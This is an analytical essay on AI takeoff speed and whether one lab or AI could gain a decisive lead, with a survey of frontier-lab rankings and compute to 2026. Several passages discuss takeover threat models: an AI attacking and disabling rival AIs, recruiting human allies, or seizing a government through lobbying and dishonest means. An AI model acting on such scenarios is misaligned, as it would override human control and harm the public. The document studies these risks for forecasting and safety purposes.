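Katja Grace pointed out in a comment on her own reading-group post that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. If a lab advances because of cheaper chips and published research, its rivals benefit from them too.

The objection is weaker for a large lab that does most of its own research in secret. Bostrom had noted that a project can contribute more to its own system than the outside world does, even if the outside world has more researchers, because few of them work on that system. Such a lab could extend its lead before crossover.

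Grace doubted that crossover would come soon after human level. In *Superintelligence 6* she imagined Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the change saves 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need to improve nearly everything its employees rely on to speed up its progress substantially. An AI that can do research contributes far more directly to a lab's work than a search engine does, so the example applies less well as labs automate more of what their researchers do.

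Grace also checked whether extra effort reliably speeds up a technology. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technology's progress. This is only one technology, but it is a reason to doubt that a sudden increase in investment would push a project to crossover.

Crossover is the point where an AI contributes more to its own improvement than outside effort does. A lab with an unusual design gets less help from the world's research, so its AI can reach crossover at a lower level of capability. An early crossover would therefore not show that the lab was about to take the lead.

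### Outgrowing the world economy

In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread instead of giving a small group a decisive advantage. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. He later made a broader case for gradual progress.

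A 10,000-fold increase would make the team as productive as one with a budget of $10 trillion, in a world economy of roughly $80 trillion. A lab with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to match that. Passing a single richer competitor takes a far smaller increase, as in the earlier example, where the break-even point was five. Christiano's estimate is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a small lab could dominate the world, but much weaker evidence about whether it could take the lead from another lab.

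The commenter diegocaleiro thought even world domination required less than Christiano supposed. A project could concentrate on a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal, and if it stole faster than the economy grew, it would come to own most of the world's wealth.

Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only if the AI is better at it than everyone else. He expected AI to be more useful for production than for war, so a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. He thought an AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked close.

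He took more seriously the possibility that the relative value of resources could change suddenly. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. That would happen only if the change were sudden and investors and governments failed to foresee it.

Another commenter, JoshuaFox, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as cases in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others answered that the Spanish benefited from epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote about takeoff, replied that an AI could find human allies too. But if a small group wins by recruiting a much larger one, its own size and technology explain only part of the victory.

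### The polarity problem

In a later draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tried to make the comparison between lag and takeoff exact. They call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the polarity problem. Their basic model has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the creation of an AI until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
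- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI then needs to carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs to protect itself.

The first AI can complete its attack after its takeoff time (TT) plus its attack time (AT). The second is safe after the lag between the projects (LT), plus its own takeoff time (TT) and defence time (DT). The first therefore wins if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time cancels, leaving AT < LT + DT, so in this model the result is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. With a lag of six months and a defence time of one month, the first AI wins if it can complete its attack in less than seven months.

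Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes that both AIs have the same takeoff time and that success depends entirely on who acts first. The apparent conflict with Bostrom comes from those assumptions. In practice, an AI 32 times as capable as its rival could probably disable that rival much sooner than an AI 1.4 times as capable could, so a shorter takeoff would reduce the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff matters again once the chance of victory depends on relative capability.

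The model is still useful because it separates the size of a lead from what the leader can do with it. Someone who expects the lag to be months, but thinks attacks and defences take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or higher. If attacks take much longer than the lag and defences are quick, even a clear leader cannot eliminate its rival. More competitors make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat each of them in time. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, and AIs with very different designs may find it particularly hard to tell which of them is ahead.

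### When the second project has a steeper path

Bostrom's basic comparison puts the second project on the same path as the first, only later, so the second can never overtake the first. But a project with a different design may improve faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that their model could give each AI its own takeoff time, in which case takeoff time no longer cancels out. The second project then finishes first if its takeoff is shorter than the leader's by more than the lag between the projects.

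If a follower starts its takeoff six months after the leader, it cannot overtake a leader whose takeoff lasts a week, whatever design it uses. If the leader's takeoff lasts a year, the follower has to finish its own in less than six months, so it has to improve more than twice as fast on average. If the leader's takeoff lasts ten years, the follower has nine and a half years and only needs to improve a little over 5 percent faster.

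A poorer lab needs a much larger design advantage than these figures suggest. In Bostrom's equation, a follower with a fifth of the leader's optimization power needs a system five times as easy to improve to keep pace. To improve twice as fast as the leader, it needs a system ten times as easy to improve. After crossover, the AI supplies most of the optimization power, so the size of the lab's staff matters less, though the lab still needs computers to run the AI.

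A design that improves faster may also be hard to recognise in advance. Bostrom noted that a new method can improve quickly while it is still worse than the established one, and that overall progress speeds up abruptly once the new method moves ahead. Ranking labs by current capability would not identify a trailing lab that had such a method.

A leader that notices a rival's better design can try to switch to it, but Bostrom thought that even a project that closely monitored its rival might need months to change its approach. The commenter Larks asked why a group with access to a rival's code could not simply run it. Daniel Filan answered that the group might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might depend on the rival's particular hardware. In a one-year takeoff, a delay of a few months could let the follower finish first. In a ten-year takeoff,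 a much smaller advantage in speed would let the follower pass the leader, but the leader would have years to adopt the better design.

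## 2018 to 2021: whether a lead still matters if progress is gradual

Bostrom's comparison suggests that a lead of a few months matters little if takeoff lasts many years. In 2018 Christiano made an influential case for expecting a gradual takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project able to take over the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether takeoff would be gradual at all.

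Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Christiano's argument depends on what people will pay for an AI that is not quite as good as the final one, rather than on emulations.

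### Why a slightly worse AI would come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one, because it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something. The earlier AI would affect economic growth and military power nearly as much. AGI would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, and the developers of those systems would be close behind whoever built AGI.

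Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. In a fast takeoff, annual growth could jump from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

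In this argument, competitors stay close because the intermediate steps are profitable. If a project can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised $50 billion six months earlier to train a less powerful AI that would still transform it, and made enormous profits in those six months. Someone could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it to seize the leader's assets. Similarly, if a poorly funded lab had a promising but unusual design, an early version would already be useful, so richer labs would notice it and have time to copy it.

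Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. In 2021 he sketched a scenario in which the output of AI systems doubles about once a year while humans do the research. AI takes over the research when it is about as fast as the humans, and the next doublings take six months, then three, and so on.

Even when progress is gradual in this way, a follower that stays six months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. The leader has about 1.4 times the follower's output while output takes a year to double, and about 2.8 times by the end of the doubling that takes three months.

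### Yudkowsky on missing ingredients and neglected ideas

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on a chat server and then argued with him directly. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that this keeps competitors close to the leader. The first nuclear reactor also had a predecessor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it was the same pile an hour earlier, with slightly less material in it. Christiano's argument holds only if the worse version arrives months or years earlier and is nearly as useful.

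Yudkowsky gave examples where most of the technology produced almost none of the effect. He knew of no earlier cryptocurrency that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions, and no earlier company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano thought evolution had produced a sudden jump in usefulness between chimpanzees and humans because it was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replied that the jump still shows what is possible, whatever the designer was aiming at.

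A system may also do very little until someone adds a missing ingredient. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that works only once its developers learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but thought it rare at the frontier, where developers have already found the easy improvements. He thought that finding a missing ingredient usually lets a follower catch up and seldom puts anyone far ahead.

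Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the transformer as a possible exception a week later, when Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, joined them. In the transcript, Christiano guessed that a well-tuned LSTM, the older architecture, lags the transformer by a factor of only about three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later measured a wider gap, which grew with scale to well over tenfold. Christiano had said that a design change worth as much as a tenfold increase in model size would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although he thought there might be one such innovation for any given important task. The later measurements therefore favour Yudkowsky's view of how much one architectural idea can be worth, but they do not show that its discoverer keeps the benefit.

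Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Christiano assumed an unrealistically alert industry. For Christiano to be right, Yudkowsky argued, the route to AGI could involve no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for valuable truths that people could discover but mostly have not. Nobody could be able to spend $1 billion on the crucial method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this was unlike most of the history of technology, because the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor worked away from where most of the money was going.

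Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would earn enough to attract all this competition. He expected regulation and slow institutions to keep it out of housing, medicine and much else, so a lab could have a powerful prototype while the economy looked normal. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and data centres left plenty of room for growth. Growth is still far below the rates in Christiano's definition. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributed part of that growth to investment in AI. A four-year doubling may still come, but Christiano said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky if a company like Google ran giant projects to automate its own work without large effects outside the company.

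### How close competitors stay when everyone is investing

Christiano expected the AI industry to become too large for one company to surprise. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and the whole industry spending trillions. A newcomer would then be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D". When Yudkowsky asked whether hundreds of billions would be enough, Christiano replied that "if you are investing hundreds of billions then it is hard to pull ahead", but added that it could still happen.

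Christiano said Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, sold them at about ten times their cost. Yudkowsky asked how it could keep such a lead in a competitive industry. Christiano guessed that it would not. He said the market had been small until recently and Google had caught up quickly with its own chips. He predicted that Nvidia's markup would shrink over the coming years and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70 percent.

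Nvidia's later results support one of Christiano's predictions and count against another. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, so investment in AI has reached the scale Christiano expected. But $65.3 billion of that revenue, or 56 percent, was profit, so five years of heavy investment did not remove Nvidia's advantage. Nvidia is an imperfect guide to how long an AI lab can stay ahead, because a training method may be easier to copy than a chip.

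Yudkowsky had similarly cited the chip manufacturer TSMC, which had an advantage its competitors lacked even though the industry had a clear roadmap and they were investing billions. Intel had held such an advantage before TSMC. He thought DeepMind had a comparable advantage in AI, because it alone knew how to combine many known techniques into something like AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes.

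A large industry can also leave gaps. Summing up after the first conversation, Yudkowsky wrote that unprecedented prototypes appear within big fields because "the key thing to invest in wasn't the competitively explored center". Trillions of dollars could go into AI while the decisive method received little funding. He said that advances often come "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". If so, a lab with an unusual design could get ahead without outspending its rivals, because hardly anyone else would be funding the same approach.

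Christiano allowed for a follower with a better design, saying that large gains can also come from "a new competitor coming up at a faster rate of progress". If people adopt the newcomer's system only when it is far better than the existing one, the frontier jumps. Christiano thought it more likely that they would start using it while it was still slightly worse, in which case the established leader would see the newcomer coming.

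They also disagreed about the atomic bomb, which Christiano considered the technology closest to Yudkowsky's picture. The Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending, so a fairly small project produced an enormous advance. But Christiano thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the United States, which accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. The example supports the idea of a sudden lead more than the idea that a poorly funded competitor would get it.

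### AlphaGo as a test case

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky thought the result should have surprised anyone who expected smooth progress. Christiano tried to measure how surprising it was using handicap stones, which give a weaker player a head start.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012 the best of them played like strong amateurs. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, which was roughly on the old trend. The jump came after that, when AlphaGo Zero, which the transcript calls AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones. Christiano first concluded that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

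He then repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, which express the difference between two players as a number of points:

- AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
- Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress.
- DeepMind had done it in about five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend.
- Faster hardware explained at least two of those years, and testing a program against versions of itself tends to exaggerate its gains.

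These adjustments suggested seven to nine years, but Christiano's final guess was about ten, which he agreed was much larger than five.

Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a measure that made the past look predictable. He did not remember AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat professional Go players. Christiano answered that his graph of Go programs dated from 2014. The trend was known before AlphaGo, but it gave the wrong forecast. Bostrom had used a similar rate of improvement in *Superintelligence* to suggest that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade.

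Christiano attributed the jump in Go to how little anyone had spent on it before. A single programmer could hold the record, so it moved a long way when a large lab started working on the game. Yudkowsky similarly said that no other team of about 15 people with a big company's computers was trying to build such a system. But they disagreed about whether AGI would follow the same pattern. Christiano thought that large jumps become rare as a field attracts money, and that deep learning already resembled a growing industry more than a series of inventions.

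AlphaGo is therefore a case of a newcomer passing the established programs with a new design, but the newcomer was also much richer, so it is weak evidence on whether a poor lab could overtake a rich one. DeepMind's ten years also measure how far it had moved from the old trend, rather than how long competitors needed to catch up. In May 2018, about half a year after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero method, Facebook released an open-source program that used a similar method and beat top professionals.

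Surprising progress and close competition can occur together in other areas too. Christiano and Yudkowsky later compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results within days of each other, which fits Christiano's view of competition.

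### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

Christiano had described the future as the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed this was right but still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He was more worried about an AI with harmful goals inside the leading project than about the project's owners.

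Kokotajlo started his argument with history, using Elo ratings to compare the military strength of countries at different dates. A 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had that advantage over the whole world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane would easily defeat planes built 30 years earlier. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before.

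Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress became 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it became 100 times faster. So a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo thought that technology projects often had leads of about this length. He offered the historical comparison as an analogy and said he was no historian. Winning battles against older weapons is also easier than controlling the world afterwards, so the 30-year figure may be too low.

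People often objected that no project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. Each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or keep them private, and it can use everything public plus whatever it has kept. If 1,000 discoveries are public, the leader has kept 60, and the next project has kept 30, the leader can use 1,060 and its rival 1,030. The other projects together may have made far more discoveries than the leader, but none can use them all. If the leader makes private discoveries slightly faster than its rival, the gap keeps growing.

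For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a whole economy has many more ways to leak than one company. Kokotajlo also thought a lab could survive without selling its discoveries. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

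Rivals might respond by sharing their research and excluding the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, since AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. Even if they succeeded, their alliance would count as another project that could win.

Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in takeoff while continuing to read everyone else's research. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He compared six months at that point to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because he had assumed progress would be 10 to 100 times faster, which makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

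### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is how many more ideas the leader has, and the other is how long the follower would need to gain that many:

Lead in years = lead in ideas / ideas the follower gains per year

A leader with 60 more ideas than its follower is 3 years ahead if the follower gains 20 a year (60 / 20 = 3). Suppose the lead later grows by half, to 90 ideas, but progress has become ten times faster and the follower now gains 200 a year. The leader is then only 0.45 years ahead (90 / 200 = 0.45), or about five months, which is 85 percent less than before.

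How a lead changes therefore depends on where new ideas come from. Kokotajlo considered a case where every project keeps everything secret and progress is proportional to the ideas a project already has. If the leader has 120 ideas and the follower has 60, and each doubles its stock every three years, the follower reaches 120 in three years, when the leader has 240. After ten years the leader has about 1,200 and the follower about 600. The leader is then ahead by ten times as many ideas as at the start, but still by three years.

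Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. The same is true of any growth curve if each project's speed depends only on its own ideas.

In his other case, the leader makes 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets 90 percent from public research. Suppose that the follower relies entirely on public ideas and that their flow roughly doubles every year. The flow rises from 20 ideas a year to 200 in about three and a half years, and the follower gains about 270 ideas in that time. The leader gets the same 270 plus 30 of its own, so its lead grows from 60 ideas to 90. The table compares the two cases once progress is ten times faster.

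| | At the start | Everything secret | 90 percent public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains per year | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 60 | 600 | 90 |
| Leader's lead in time | 3 years | 3 years | 0.45 years |

The calculation also shows why the original argument seemed convincing. Thirty years at the old pace produces 600 ideas, and so does 3 years at ten times that pace. When Kokotajlo assumed that a leader could keep a 3-year lead, he was in effect assuming that its lead could grow from 60 ideas to 600. He now wrote that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

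A reader asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and that a better model could use ideas directly. The 600-idea threshold does so, and it makes the public case look slightly less bad for the leader. The leader's advantage over the follower has grown in absolute terms, from 60 ideas to 90, but far too slowly to become decisive.

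### What could still make a lead decisive

After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if progress were fast enough, and that leads of this length were reasonably common at the time. He gave up the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead as everyone's progress accelerated.

The share of research the leader does itself then becomes crucial. Kokotajlo suggested that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research in-house at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

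Extending the example shows how that could happen. If the flow of public ideas keeps doubling every year until it is 100 times its original rate, it will have added about 3,000 ideas after seven years. A leader that makes 10 percent of its new ideas in-house would be about 390 ahead, which is short of the 600 it needs. A leader that makes 30 percent in-house would be about 1,330 ahead. At the final rate, the follower would need eight months to gain that many ideas, and the lead needed to be decisive is less than four months.

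That result assumes no rival has secrets of its own. If the leader did 30 percent of all research in secret and its closest rival did 25 percent, the leader would end up only about 270 ideas ahead. Independent rediscovery would narrow the gap further. A large share of the world's research therefore helps a leader much less when another lab's share is almost as large.

Leaks also affect how much a lead matters. A commenter on the review suggested that AI research might speed up much more than spying and other social processes do, which would make it easier to accumulate secrets than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

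Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo was also narrower than it had seemed. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company, or the AIs that controlled it, might take over the government through lobbying, activism and some less honest methods, rather than fight the United States. The government's resources would then matter as well as the lab's.

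Another commenter pointed out that ideas are not interchangeable. Researchers entering a field make the easy discoveries quickly, then face harder ones. Different projects could therefore advance quickly in different fields, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability while remaining ordinary in the rest. Counting ideas would miss this, because a follower with an unusual design might have fewer ideas in total but be the only lab with the most important one.

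Kokotajlo's model also assumes that all projects are equally good at turning old ideas into new ones, so a follower can never pass a leader in the all-secret case. A follower with a better design could overtake by generating new ideas faster. For example, if the leader starts with 120 ideas and doubles them every three years, while the follower starts with 60 and doubles them every two, both have 480 after six years and the follower then moves ahead. Public research makes the outcome harder to predict, because much of it may suit the leader's design better than the follower's.

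## 2017 to 2026: which labs led, and whether they had the most resources

OpenAI passed Google using a design that Google had published. In Kokotajlo's model, a follower that relies on public ideas stays behind a leader that also has private ones, so something other than the published design must explain how OpenAI got ahead.

### How OpenAI passed Google

After Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, any lab could build on it. OpenAI committed early to making transformers larger. Its first GPT model, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models in January 2020, which gave the company reason to expect a much larger model to be worth its cost.

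Google had far more money than OpenAI. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $26 billion on research and development in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, then built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. But Google spread its resources over many projects, and OpenAI used more compute on the one that turned out to matter. Training GPT-3 took about ten times as much compute as training the largest version of T5, a leading Google language model of 2019.

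In the earlier example, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute had to make up the difference with a more efficient design. OpenAI didn't need one, because it used the same architecture as Google and put more compute into a single model. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a large industry can leave a crucial method underfunded, but it is not evidence that an unusual design can beat greater resources.

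Google was also slow to release its language models. Its researchers described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but the public could not use either. A chatbot that stated falsehoods could damage Google's reputation and its search business, while a startup had much less to lose. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that did better than GPT-3 on most standard tests. PaLM may have been the best language model in the world for part of that year, but Google did not offer it to consumers during that time.

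OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Google had invented the transformer architecture that GPT-4 used and had more computers than OpenAI, but it took another 11 months, until February 2024, to release a model of about GPT-4's standard.

### Changes of lead since GPT-4

Three rankings help show who has led since then. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people choose between two anonymous answers, and their votes are turned into Elo ratings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into an Intelligence Index. The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same with a larger collection of benchmarks. The table lists the main changes in the lead, though the rankings sometimes disagreed.

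| Date | Lab and model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Well ahead of every other public model |
| March 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | First model to pass GPT-4 on Arena |
| August 2024 | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | Google's first time at the top of Arena |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | First model trained to reason at length |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top of Arena by a wide margin |
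| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Top of the Intelligence Index |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Top of Arena and the Intelligence Index |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Top of the Intelligence Index |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |

The margins between the leading labs in 2026 were mostly small. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 60 at the end of April, against 57 for both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places. In early October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a three-lab race in which Anthropic led the Intelligence Index and Google led Arena.

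Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue that it had scored 174.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Fable 5.2 still led the Intelligence Index, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62. Which lab leads can therefore depend on how much a user will pay per question.

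Some of these differences are also too small to be certain of. Epoch AI estimates a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, and a 99 percent chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. A three-point gap on this index is therefore a real difference, and Fable 5.2's five-point lead in November was a clear one.

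The lead has changed hands repeatedly since 2023, but always among three labs that all build large language models on the transformer. Their biggest design change was o1, from OpenAI, which was already at or near the frontier.

### Resources and rank

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with much less money than Google or OpenAI had. If resources decided the labs' ranking, Anthropic should have stayed third at best. The best figures on compute come from Epoch AI, which measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's total from the electrical capacity of the company's data centres. Its figures for the other labs are less certain.

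| Lab | Computing power | Spending | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | $50 billion on compute planned for 2026 | Close second, or level with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million at the end of 2025, but well below OpenAI | Nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 | First on most rankings |
| Google | Huge company total; Google DeepMind's share unclear | One of four companies planning $745 billion of investment in 2026 | Third on capability, sometimes first on Arena |
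| Meta | Huge company total; the AI lab's share unclear | Another of the four, with at least $279 billion in future commitments | Well behind the top three |
| xAI | Owns very large data centres through its parent, SpaceX | No comparable figure | Outside the top three |

OpenAI's spending figure comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which clawdbytes (2026) reported. Anthropic's comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The figures for planned investment and Meta's commitments come from a *Financial Times* analysis, reported in Russian in The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026). Investment in infrastructure differs from spending on compute because a company may use a data centre it builds for many years or rent it to others.

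Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab passing a richer rival, OpenAI. But the difference in compute was not large. If OpenAI had at most 1.7 times as much compute, Anthropic needed a design at most 1.7 times as efficient to match it. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement in efficiency per year, a gain of that size takes less than three months. Both compute totals include the chips that serve customers, so the ratio for research and training alone could be higher or lower.

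Anthropic is also no longer poor. Its annual spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, You estimates, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A high rank is partly a cause of large resources, as in Sytsma's self-reinforcing lead, so figures from 2026 overstate the resources the leader had when it caught up.

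Google shows why a company's wealth is a poor measure of its lab's resources. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that much of Google's share is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google uses it for other products or rents it out. One customer is Anthropic, which has overtaken Google and can use chips it could never have built itself.

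Meta is the strongest evidence that money alone is not enough. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with far less money than Meta, was much closer to the top, with its Kimi K3.1 Pro trailing the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

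The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta because the score of 44 does not cover its stronger model, Muse Wonder Full. Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 and hired many researchers from competitors, and a new team may need time. In 2023, Google also looked like a rich lab that had fallen behind, and it recovered.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has concentrated on building compute quickly. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, as Epoch AI observes. Its Colossus data centres have not put it among Benaich's three leading labs. Mowshowitz suggested in *AI #196*, in November 2026, that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute".

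Data does not explain the order either. FutureSearch, a research company, compared the five labs and ranked Google far ahead on data because of its search engine, YouTube and email. It judged that Anthropic had by far the least data but the best models, and concluded that data matters less than people think.

All three leading labs have access to enormous amounts of compute, and no lab without such access has taken the overall lead. Among labs that have it, the amount of compute poorly predicts their ranking. Rich companies that fall behind also have plenty of opportunity to catch up by spending more. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the combined investment of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

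### How far behind the followers are

Most published measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models usually come from Chinese labs with much less compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The gap between closed and open models therefore also roughly measures how far poorer labs trail richer ones.

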